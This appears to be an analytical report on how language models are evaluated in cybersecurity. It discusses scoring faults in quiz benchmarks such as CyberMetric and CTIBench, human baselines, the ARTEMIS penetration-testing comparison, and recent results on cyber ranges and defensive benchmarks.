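- I is inference, in which model m writes a reply under limits on length and randomness.
- E is extraction, which finds the answer in the reply and marks it.
- A is aggregation, which combines the marks into a score.

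Suppose a dataset includes a question on who exploited CVE-2026-21509, and the answer key lists B, for APT28 (also called Fancy Bear). The prompt lists four groups and instructs the model to answer with a letter. The model outputs, "This was Fancy Bear, so the answer is B." If the extraction code accepts only single-letter replies, this answer counts as wrong in the total score.

Researchers can test a change to answer extraction or aggregation by re-scoring stored replies. The replies are the same, so any change in the score must come from how they were scored. Testing a change to the prompt or the inference settings requires new replies. A difference in scores is then harder to interpret, because the company may have updated its model in the meantime without changing the name.

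### Disputed answer keys

Berriche and colleagues flagged questions because models disagreed with the answer key. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of these against authoritative sources and found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. The models had therefore made the same mistake in about two-thirds of the disputes. This supports the concern that a quiz filtered by models, as CyberMetric was, may keep errors that the models share.

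Some answer keys were plainly wrong. In one question, the correct total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data is 52 bytes, but the key lists 60.

Other cases are less clear. For the flaw CVE-2021-42141, the CTIBench key uses the rating from the US National Vulnerability Database, which is based on serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The database also shows a lower rating from CISA, based on damage only to availability. GPT-5.4 marked the key as wrong and chose CISA's rating because the flaw's description mentions only a denial of service. That choice is reasonable, but the test builders had copied their answer from an official source.

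### The placeholder that silenced four models

CyberMetric's prompt ends with the instruction "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'". X stands for the letter of the chosen option, but four of the ten models didn't treat it that way. Google's Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404 of the 500 questions, often repeating it until it reached the length limit. Foundation-Sec, a small security model, returned nothing on 490. The scoring code counted all of these replies as wrong.

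| Model | Released prompt | Standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 4.0% | 95.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 19.2% | 93.4% |
| Primus-Merged | 17.2% | 86.0% |
| Foundation-Sec | 1.0% | 85.2% |

Berriche and colleagues report that removing the placeholder restored valid replies from all four. The standard settings also made locally run models write at least 50 tokens. That alone would prevent an empty reply, so the placeholder may not account for the whole difference.

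The randomness of a model's output can also change its score. The CyberMetric paper specifies settings that make output fairly random, but the released script omits them. When Berriche and colleagues used the paper's settings with the original prompt, Primus-Merged's score rose from 17.2% to 57.2%. Of its 500 answers, 237 went from being marked wrong to being marked right, and 37 went the other way. The model itself was unchanged, but it wrote its answer in the required form more often when its output was more random.

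These faults don't explain why GPT-4o beat the human volunteers on CyberMetric, because they lowered models' scores. The strongest models in the audit were barely affected. GPT-5.4 scored 96.0% with both the released and the standard settings.

### Replies that stopped before the answer

Testing software often stops a model's output at a certain character, which saves time and keeps answers short. In RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions about security knowledge and tools, that character is a line break.

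Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The evaluation software stopped each reply at a line break, which came during the reasoning, so every reply ended before the answer and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed this stop rule and let the model finish, it scored 85.9%. The rule may have worked well for older models that answered immediately.

A length limit caused a similar failure on SecEval, a test of 2,189 multiple-choice questions that can have more than one correct answer. Its code limits each reply to five tokens, enough for a few letters. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft service that rejects any limit below 16 tokens, so every request failed.

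The software then saved the error messages as GPT-5.4's answers and searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the answer key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Both faults would have been immediately obvious from the stored replies, but not from a table of scores. A score far below chance is a good reason to read some of the replies.

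### Two readable answers out of a thousand

In one CTIBench task, the model reads descriptions of 1,000 software flaws and gives the CWE category for each. The scoring code looks for a CWE ID on the last line of the reply. It found only two IDs in all of Gemma-4's replies. Many replies contained text but no ID, and one just repeated the number 262594.

Both of the readable answers were right. CTIBench's code leaves unreadable replies out of the calculation, so it gave Gemma-4 a perfect score:

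| How the score was calculated | Gemma-4's score |
|---|---|
| Right answers ÷ readable answers | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% |
| Right answers ÷ all questions | 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2% |
| New replies with the standard settings | 70.9% |

The first two figures come from the same stored replies. Dividing by all the questions describes that run more accurately, but 0.2% is still a poor measure of how well Gemma-4 can classify flaws. To measure that, Berriche and colleagues had to change the settings and generate new replies.

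Scores barely change for models that follow the requested format. On the same task, GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% originally and 74.2% with the standard settings. The audit did not cover the older models in Alam and colleagues' CTIBench comparison. Their scores are probably sound if they answered in the requested format, but the number of replies the code left out is worth checking.

Different extraction rules can also produce different scores from the same readable replies. RedSage-Bench's code reports several such scores without identifying a main one. Primus-Merged often gave the right letter and then kept writing, so it scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning did.

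### When a related group counts as the right answer

CTIBench scores answers to its 50 attribution reports under a strict rule and a lenient one, which also accepts related groups. For example, when the correct answer was "SideCopy", Llama 3.3 answered with a related group, "Transparent Tribe", which was marked wrong under the strict rule but accepted under the lenient one.

Llama 3.3 got 22 of the 50 reports right (44%) under the strict rule and 35 (70%) under the lenient one. The largest difference was for Qwen3.6, which rose from 32% to 62%. The answers were the same under both rules, so these differences come only from the scoring.

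Berriche and colleagues also report gaps of up to 70 points. The largest is between Llama 3.3's lenient score on CTIBench (70%) and its score on AthenaBench's attribution task (0%), which uses different attack descriptions as well as a stricter scoring rule. Only 26 of the 70 points come from CTIBench's lenient marking of aliases and related groups.

With the standard settings, which accept true aliases but not related groups, Llama 3.3 scored 38% on CTIBench and 18% on AthenaBench. The remaining 20-point gap may be because AthenaBench's questions are harder. Anyone who averaged the original scores, or used them to judge whether the model had improved, would have confused the difficulty of the questions with the scoring rules.

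The two benchmarks' scores for rating the severity of flaws also run in opposite directions. CTIBench reports the average error, so lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage score where higher is better. Sorting both sets of scores from high to low would put the worst model first on CTIBench.

### How the rankings changed

These faults affected some models far more than others, so they could change how the models compared. Berriche and colleagues ranked the ten models on each benchmark before and after standardising the settings, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. A negative value means the order tended to reverse.

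| Benchmark | Original scores, lowest to highest | Standardised scores, lowest to highest | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU computer security | 36.0–87.0% | 74.0–90.0% | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 0.3–78.0% | 57.0–82.0% | 0.03 |
| AthenaBench | 21.0–76.8% | 50.6–75.3% | 0.42 |
| SecBench | 33.9–85.2% | 66.3–89.7% | 0.50 |
| CTIBench | 27.3–55.8% | 37.5–55.4% | 0.64 |
| SECURE | 25.8–92.4% | 79.7–92.5% | 0.65 |
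| RedSage-Bench | 25.5–90.9% | 75.1–91.1% | 0.71 |
| CyberMetric | 1.0–96.8% | 85.2–96.2% | 0.73 |

The lowest scores rose sharply, while the highest changed by only a few points. The original scores had greatly understated the knowledge of many apparently weak models.

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as the exception, but by their own figures it moved from last on SecEval, with its original score of 0.3%, to first with the standard settings. Their published ranking shows no movement for GPT-5.4, which is possible only if the repaired score of 81.4% was used as the original. The RedSage-Bench ranking likewise uses Qwen3.6's repaired score of 85.9% instead of its original 0.0%.

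If we restore the original scores, each of the ten models moves at least three places on at least one benchmark. The correlation falls from 0.03 to −0.52 on SecEval and from 0.71 to 0.39 on RedSage-Bench. The published results therefore understate how much the released code can distort a ranking.

The choice of questions doesn't explain the large shifts. Berriche and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples of the questions and reranked the models on each. Every shift of three or more places went in the same direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The exact order of models with similar scores is less certain, especially on the MMLU test, which has only 100 questions.

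Four of the ten models in that test were specially trained for security, and three of them took the top three places in the original results. With the standard settings, all four were in the bottom half. A company that relied on the original, faulty comparison would have had good reason to pay for a specialised model, although the results with standard settings were good reason not to.

### Do 23 tasks measure one thing?

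The audit also found a result that seems to support using quizzes. Berriche and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Across 23 tasks and ten models, one component explained 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single axis, so more tasks would add little new information.

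If that is right, a quick quiz could rank models almost as well as a much more elaborate set of tests. But the 95% figure is probably too high because of how the table was prepared. According to the paper, the table has a row for each task and a column for each model, and the columns were standardised. This puts each model's scores on a common scale, but ranking the models requires putting each task's scores on a common scale. The main pattern in the table is therefore likely to be that some tasks are easier than others for every model.

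The published scores support this explanation. Scores on SecEval and AthenaBench's attribution task have a correlation of only about 0.2 across the ten models, which would be very surprising if a single axis of model strength explained nearly all the variation in scores. Repeating the analysis with standardised scores for 21 of the 23 tasks gives a first component that explains about 73% of the variance.

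Other researchers have found similar results outside security. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

A figure of around 73% still supports using a quiz as a rough first filter, at least among models as different as these ten, which range from small open models to GPT-5.4. It is consistent with AthenaBench, where models with better quiz scores usually did better on short applied problems.

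But it is less clear what the shared axis measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. In Zhu's data, the factor closely followed release dates. If it mostly reflects size and release date, a buyer may learn little from a quiz beyond the familiar fact that large new models are better than small old ones.

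The variation that a single general score doesn't explain can matter too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number per model predicted benchmark scores well, although some models were better in one field and worse in another. Zhu tested how well other benchmarks could predict scores on four tests of professional work and tool use. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. This small improvement suggests that one general score leaves out something useful.

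Similar tasks can rank models differently. CTIBench and AthenaBench both include a task in which models rate the severity of vulnerabilities. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the reported Kendall's tau of 0.29 means that the two benchmarks ranked about 29 pairs in the same order and about 16 in opposite orders. Agreement on attribution was only slightly lower. A general measure of model strength is therefore little help to someone choosing between two models with similar scores.

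### Good rankings and poor performance

The analysis compares models with each other and discards the level of their scores, so even a share of 95% would not show whether a model is ready to do an analyst's work. Standardising subtracts each task's average score and divides by the spread of its scores, so a task on which the models average 92% is treated the same as one on which they average 3%.

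With the standard settings, the ten models scored 85% to 96% on CyberMetric, but none scored above 8.3% (five of 60 questions) on CTIBench's technique task. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.7, so a company could use CyberMetric to pick one of the better models for listing techniques and still end up with one that rarely produces a complete and correct list.

The analysis also can't show whether models are better than people, because the table has no human results. Experts might do well on tasks where models do badly, or they might struggle with the same ones, and a strong correlation among models is compatible with either.

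### Standard settings are also a choice

Some of the corrected settings fix obvious faults, such as treating an error message as an answer. Berriche and colleagues name four others that are matters of judgement: how to find the answer in a reply, how to count unreadable replies, whether to give credit for related groups, and whether to make the model write an answer.

Instead of scoring a model's written answer, evaluators can score the option to which it assigns the highest probability. On RedSage-Bench, this raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% but lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. Neither method is generally better, but scoring written answers is closer to how analysts use a model, since they normally read what it writes.

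Scoring rules can also penalize unreadable replies too harshly. For AthenaBench's severity task, Berriche and colleagues count an unreadable rating as an error of 10 points, the full CVSS scale. The Office flaw from January has a score of 7.8, so even the worst readable answer, 0, would be off by only 7.8 points. A model would therefore score better with an absurd rating than with one the software can't read.

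Whether format errors should count depends on how a team will use the model. Berriche and colleagues argue that none of the eight benchmarks is designed to test formatting, so a model shouldn't lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong place. That makes sense if an analyst will read the model's replies. But if another program has to load them into a database, a missing code is a real failure, and the original score may be more informative than the repaired one.

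The standard settings also use GPT-5.4 to find and mark the answers, although it is one of the ten models under test. To check for bias, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the other nine models' replies again on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two markers agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 ranked first with both. Human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 had marked 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases correctly. Marking these answers is much easier than grading an intelligence report, because the marker has the correct answer and only has to find the model's.

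On AthenaBench, the models' ranking depended much more on how the replies were generated than on how they were marked. When Berriche and colleagues changed how they generated the replies but marked them with the same simple program, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.34. When they kept the new replies and replaced the program with GPT-5.4, the correlation between the rankings before and after that change was 0.99. But on MMLU, both changes mattered a great deal.

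The study ran the standard settings only once, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the models answered again. It also examined reliability, not validity, as the paper acknowledges. Repairing CyberMetric's prompt makes its score a better measure of how many of its questions a model can answer, but those questions still test knowledge of facts rather than the ability to sort a queue of reports.

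Berriche and colleagues didn't test any people on the benchmarks, and human scores would need different checks. CyberMetric's volunteers filled in an online form, so they could not lose marks for copying a placeholder or writing too much before their answer. A study that compares people with models has to make sure both can answer in a form the marker will accept.

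## Which people, models and tools are compared

A fair claim that a model outperforms experts requires more than a shared answer format. The people must be experts in the work the test covers, and there must be enough of them to represent their profession. They need the same tasks, tools and time as the model, and researchers must score both by the same rules. Researchers must also state whether the model beat the average expert, the best expert or a team of experts, because their scores can be very different.

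### What a human baseline needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns several of these conditions into a checklist for companies that publish tests of their own models. A report that meets the checklist describes who the human participants were and how the researchers recruited them and got their best work. It also gives statistics for human performance and explains how the human test differed from the model's. If nobody tested people, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

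The checklist is for tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues say many of its points also apply to cybersecurity. It covers a study's reporting, not its quality, so a study with three poorly chosen participants could pass by describing them honestly. Even that would improve on the model reports that McCaslin and colleagues criticise, which describe scores as "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

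Which people a model should be compared with depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. That suits a study of how close AI is to general human ability, but most such adults have never mapped an attack to ATT&CK, so outperforming them would show little about how a model compares with threat analysts. The paper also recommends giving people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the model, which is good advice for any comparison.

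Researchers often don't report how much time people had when they compare them with models. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 had human baselines, and only one of the 49 stated the time limit. A model that outscores experts given two minutes per question might not outscore experts given an hour.

Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on how the experts' results are combined. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task with the same computing and time budgets, and uses the best attempt as the baseline. If two experts each solve half the tasks, and their successes are independent, at least one of them succeeds on 75% of the tasks. A model that solves 60% would score higher than either expert but lower than the baseline.

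Good human baselines take many hours of skilled work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), skilled professionals, some of them from cybersecurity, spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. On the two sets with longer tasks, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. We therefore can't assume that experts would score near 100% on a test just because other experts wrote its answer key.

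CyberMetric meets some of these conditions, although its volunteers came partly from the researchers' own contacts and GPT-4o may have had tools that the volunteers lacked. Keppler and colleagues had no human contestants for their certificate questions, but they gave the 80% pass mark as a point of comparison. CyberThreat-Eval had neither human contestants nor another point of comparison. The trials of AI assistants compared analysts who had an assistant with analysts who didn't, so they can't show whether a model working alone would beat either group.

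### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a fair comparison. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI had ten professionals and several AI agents do penetration testing, which means looking for security weaknesses with the owner's permission. They tested the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines and were in everyday use.

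The professionals' expertise was relevant and fairly well documented. Seven had found software flaws that received CVE identifiers, and the others did security testing or related work for a living. Each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours over four days. People and agents used the same kind of virtual machine and had the same student-level access to the network.

The university's IT staff helped check the reports. Each valid weakness earned 1 to 8 points for its severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit.

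Lin and colleagues also built one of the systems compared, a scaffold called ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the job into tasks and assigns them to other models, with instructions written for each task. A separate module checks every finding before submission. They tested one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that rotated among five supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and assigned the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.

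These are some of the results, with places out of 15:

| Contestant | Place | Score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 90.0 | 8 of 8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 of 3 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |
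| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent, and CyAgent is an older research scaffold for security tasks. Three other agents found nothing and don't appear in the ranking.

The ARTEMIS scaffold, running a mix of models, outperformed nine of the ten professionals on a real network. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models do better than people on quizzes but worse on realistic work. The other scaffolds' results fit that idea better, since Codex outperformed only two professionals and CyAgent outperformed none.

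Whether ARTEMIS "outperformed the professionals" also depends on the statistic used. The mixed-model version scored 34 points above the ten professionals' average of 61 and 16 points below the best of them. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten but scored below their average and median. Together, the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, compared with nine for the mixed-model version, but they spent about ten times as many hours.

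Ten people are also a small sample, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is too small for firm statistical tests. If the ten fairly represent similar professionals, the mixed-model version of ARTEMIS would outscore between 60% and 98% of that group. That range doesn't account for variation in the agent's own score. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and a second run might have scored quite differently.

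The mixed-model ARTEMIS's high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would still have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone. First place depends more on the formula, because the professional who came fourth overall had the highest severity score.

### False reports, unequal conditions and cost

The checkers rejected seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports as invalid or duplicates, compared with only two of the professionals' 71. The scoring rules did not penalize rejected reports, although someone at the university had to investigate each one.

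A small penalty of three points for each rejected report, equal to the severity score of a medium weakness, would move the mixed-model ARTEMIS from second to third and the GPT-5 version from seventh to tenth. Even without a penalty, these false-report rates would matter to a security team deciding how much checking to plan for.

The conditions were similar but not equal. The winner did a lot of preparatory work before receiving the virtual machine, and might otherwise have finished behind ARTEMIS. But ARTEMIS may have had an advantage too. An appendix describes how the researchers compared its work with that of the second-best professional and then designed a new version of the scaffold. They don't appear to say whether the scored runs used that version. If so, the scaffold was designed using a competitor's work on the same network.

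Tools also affected which weaknesses people and agents found. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness that was easy to reach through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, missed it. On an older server, using text commands helped ARTEMIS. The professionals gave up when their browsers would not load the server's web page, while ARTEMIS found the weakness there.

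Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each weakness at one or more hint levels. Its main problem was probably recognising what deserved attention, a step that benchmark questions often remove.

The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The version that cost $18 an hour used only GPT-5 and came seventh. The abstract mentions both the second place and the $18 cost, which it compares with $60 an hour for a professional, so a reader could easily think the second-place version cost $18.

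The $60 is also only a rough comparison. It comes from the average salary of an American penetration tester, while the study's participants earned up to $200 an hour. The agents' costs cover only the use of the models, not the time of the researcher who watched every run, ready to stop it, or the member of the IT department who monitored the network. With supervision added to its $59 an hour, the second-place agent may not have been cheaper than a salaried tester.

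Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, but this comparison covered only ten hours, which may have favoured agents that can investigate several machines at once. The IT team also knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that it would normally have blocked, so the study can't show how ARTEMIS would do against defenders who were trying to stop it.

### One model in five scaffolds

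Five of the agents used GPT-5, so their results show how much the scaffold can matter:

| Scaffold | Score with GPT-5 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | Worked throughout the ten scored hours |
| Codex | 38.6 | Stopped in under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | Stopped in just under two hours |
| MAPTA | 0 | Refused the task |
| Incalmo | 0 | Stalled at an early stage |

GPT-5 outperformed half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but a researcher who tested it only in CyAgent would have concluded that it was worse than all of them.

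MAPTA's score of zero is a poor measure of ability because it came from a refusal, and its model, GPT-5, attempted the same task in other scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Code also refused, although its model, Claude Sonnet 4, worked without refusals in ARTEMIS. A company that saw only a zero in a table could mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

Part of ARTEMIS's advantage came from running longer. Codex earned nearly three quarters of the score of ARTEMIS's GPT-5 version in less than a thirtieth of the time. Lin and colleagues didn't keep restarting Codex to fill its ten hours, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better organisation and how much from longer work.

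The choice of scaffold made almost no difference on short puzzles. Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden string. GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, which is consistent with 18 and 17 successes out of 37. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore fail to show most of what a good scaffold adds on long tasks.

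Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 also ranked in opposite order on the two tests. In CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by about 11 percentage points on Cybench but scored four points lower on the university network. Each model had only one run on the network, so the four-point gap may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues attribute the much larger gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the strength of the models. That is plausible, but the better version also switched supervising models between sessions, which may have helped it try new approaches. Separating the two explanations would require testing a version that used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout.

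Scaffolds also matter in threat intelligence, though not equally for every task. Chen and colleagues' agent greatly improved GPT-4o's profiles of attackers but not its technique mapping. Cheng and colleagues' software did produce large gains in technique mapping. Any claim about GPT-4o's abilities in this field is therefore partly about the software used with it.

### Why the date of the model matters

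CyberThreat-Eval's preprint appeared in March 2026, but the newest model it tested dated from early 2025, so the publication date makes the results look more current than they are.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how fast their cyber skills are improving. It measures these skills using time horizons, which are based on how long human experts would take on the tasks a model can complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about two hours.

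In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. The growth over any period is

growth = 2^(months elapsed / months per doubling)

Capabilities that double every eight months grow about 2.8 times in a year, and those that double every 4.7 months grow about 5.9 times. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. If threat intelligence skills had grown at even roughly this rate, CyberThreat-Eval's scores would have been badly out of date when the preprint appeared.

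They may not have grown that fast, since AISI's estimate comes from other kinds of security tasks. AISI also calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

Comparisons on a fixed test are easier to interpret. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, gives results for FrontierCyber, a set of 226 offensive challenges on real systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

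Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes tests that the security company Forescout also repeated after a year. In 2025, 55% of 50 models failed at basic vulnerability research. In 2026, all the models tested completed both research tasks. This comparison is weaker because a different selection of models could account for some of the change.

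Evidence of progress on threat intelligence is mixed. Newer models did much better than older ones on SIABench's incident questions, but in Cheng and colleagues' test of technique mapping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only slightly better than GPT-4o. So we can't estimate a 2026 model's score on CyberThreat-Eval by adjusting GPT-4o's score for the general rate of progress, and would have to run the newer model.

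### The hardest cyber range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In its earlier ranges, AISI had placed a weak route for models to find, but it left none in this one.

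Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, since they are consistent with a long-run success rate as low as 76%.

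Several conditions in the range helped the models, and AISI listed many of them in its technical report. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, the range's network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results.

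Despite these caveats, Zero Energy is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can carry out a long and difficult security task without human help. But the published results compare models only with each other, so they don't show how models rank against people. A skilled penetration tester might take two days or a month to get through the same range, or might never get in.

### Finding flaws, investigating attacks and fixing code

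Other recent tests focus more on defence. The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, combines three tests of finding and fixing flaws in software. In two of them, which have 120 and 131 tasks, the agent has to find a flaw in a real project's code and repair it without breaking anything else. In the third, the agent looks for flaws that expert reviewers have already confirmed.

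The agents work from source code and never have to build a working attack. Two of the three datasets are private, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on the questions. The published charts count safety blocks separately from successes, so a refusal doesn't look like a failed attempt.

This makes the index useful to a company that wants to secure its own software. It doesn't cover who is attacking whom, and incident response was only planned at launch. The experts who confirmed the flaws provided an answer key and didn't compete against the models.

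Cisco's benchmark is broader. Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, describe 1,294 challenges in four families and compare 28 models. Different models came first in attack, investigation and repair. The scores come from Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, a Russian news report on the release:

| Type of work | Size | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges | 850 | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
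| Attacks on live vulnerable systems | 229 | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating incidents | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repairing flaws in code | 178 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

The missing scores in this table make it unsafe to conclude that OpenAI's models are better at attack and Anthropic's at defence. Ten of the 28 models have no attack results, eight of them because their providers refused the tasks or don't offer the models for such work. Those ten have seven of the eight best scores for investigation, and some of them might have beaten GPT-6 Cyber at attack if they had attempted the tasks.

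Price was a poor guide to performance. The average cost per CTF challenge ranged from $0.06 to $3.84 across models. The cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the challenges, more than any of the three most expensive models.

Yang and Karbasi used one basic scaffold for the attack and investigation tasks and another for repairs. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the ARTEMIS results suggest that a more elaborate scaffold could raise some scores considerably, especially on long tasks. Yang and Karbasi used a language model to judge whether each repair had fixed the flaw. As a check on its judgements, they also report whether a known attack still worked and whether the repaired software passed its project's own tests.

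The comparison was slightly dated when Cisco published it on 2 December. Its scores run to 10 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (商傳媒, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out after that date.

### Where people and threat intelligence are missing

Of the realistic tests in this table, only the oldest reports results for human contestants, and only one comes close to threat intelligence:

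| Test | Work | Human contestants | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS study, 2025 | Finding weaknesses in a live network | Ten | No |
| FrontierCyber, 2026 | Offensive challenges | None reported | No |
| Zero Energy, 2026 | Breaking into a simulated network | None reported | No |
| Cyber Index, 2026 | Finding and fixing flaws in code | None reported | No |
| Sec-ACE, 2026 | Attack, investigation and repair | None reported | In part |

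The investigation tasks in Sec-ACE are the partial exception. Agents examine records from Windows networks, reconstruct what an attacker did and analyse phishing campaigns. A threat analyst needs some of the same skills, but these tasks are mainly the work of a security operations centre.

The top score on questions about hunting for threats in Windows records was 64.3%, well below the 86.9% for attacks on live systems. The questions and scoring differ, so the gap doesn't prove that defence is harder for models.

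An earlier test by the security company Simbian produced a similar contrast. Security Today (2026) reported in April that none of 11 models passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each of the attackers' tactics, ranging from 25% to 63% depending on the tactic. Simbian's researchers argue that defence is inherently harder because attackers know when they have succeeded, while defenders may not know whether there is more to find.

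That argument also applies to deep search, where an analyst has to decide when to stop looking for evidence. But neither Simbian's test nor Sec-ACE's investigation tasks measure how well an agent sorts a queue of news articles, searches the web for more about an incident or writes the report that customers receive.
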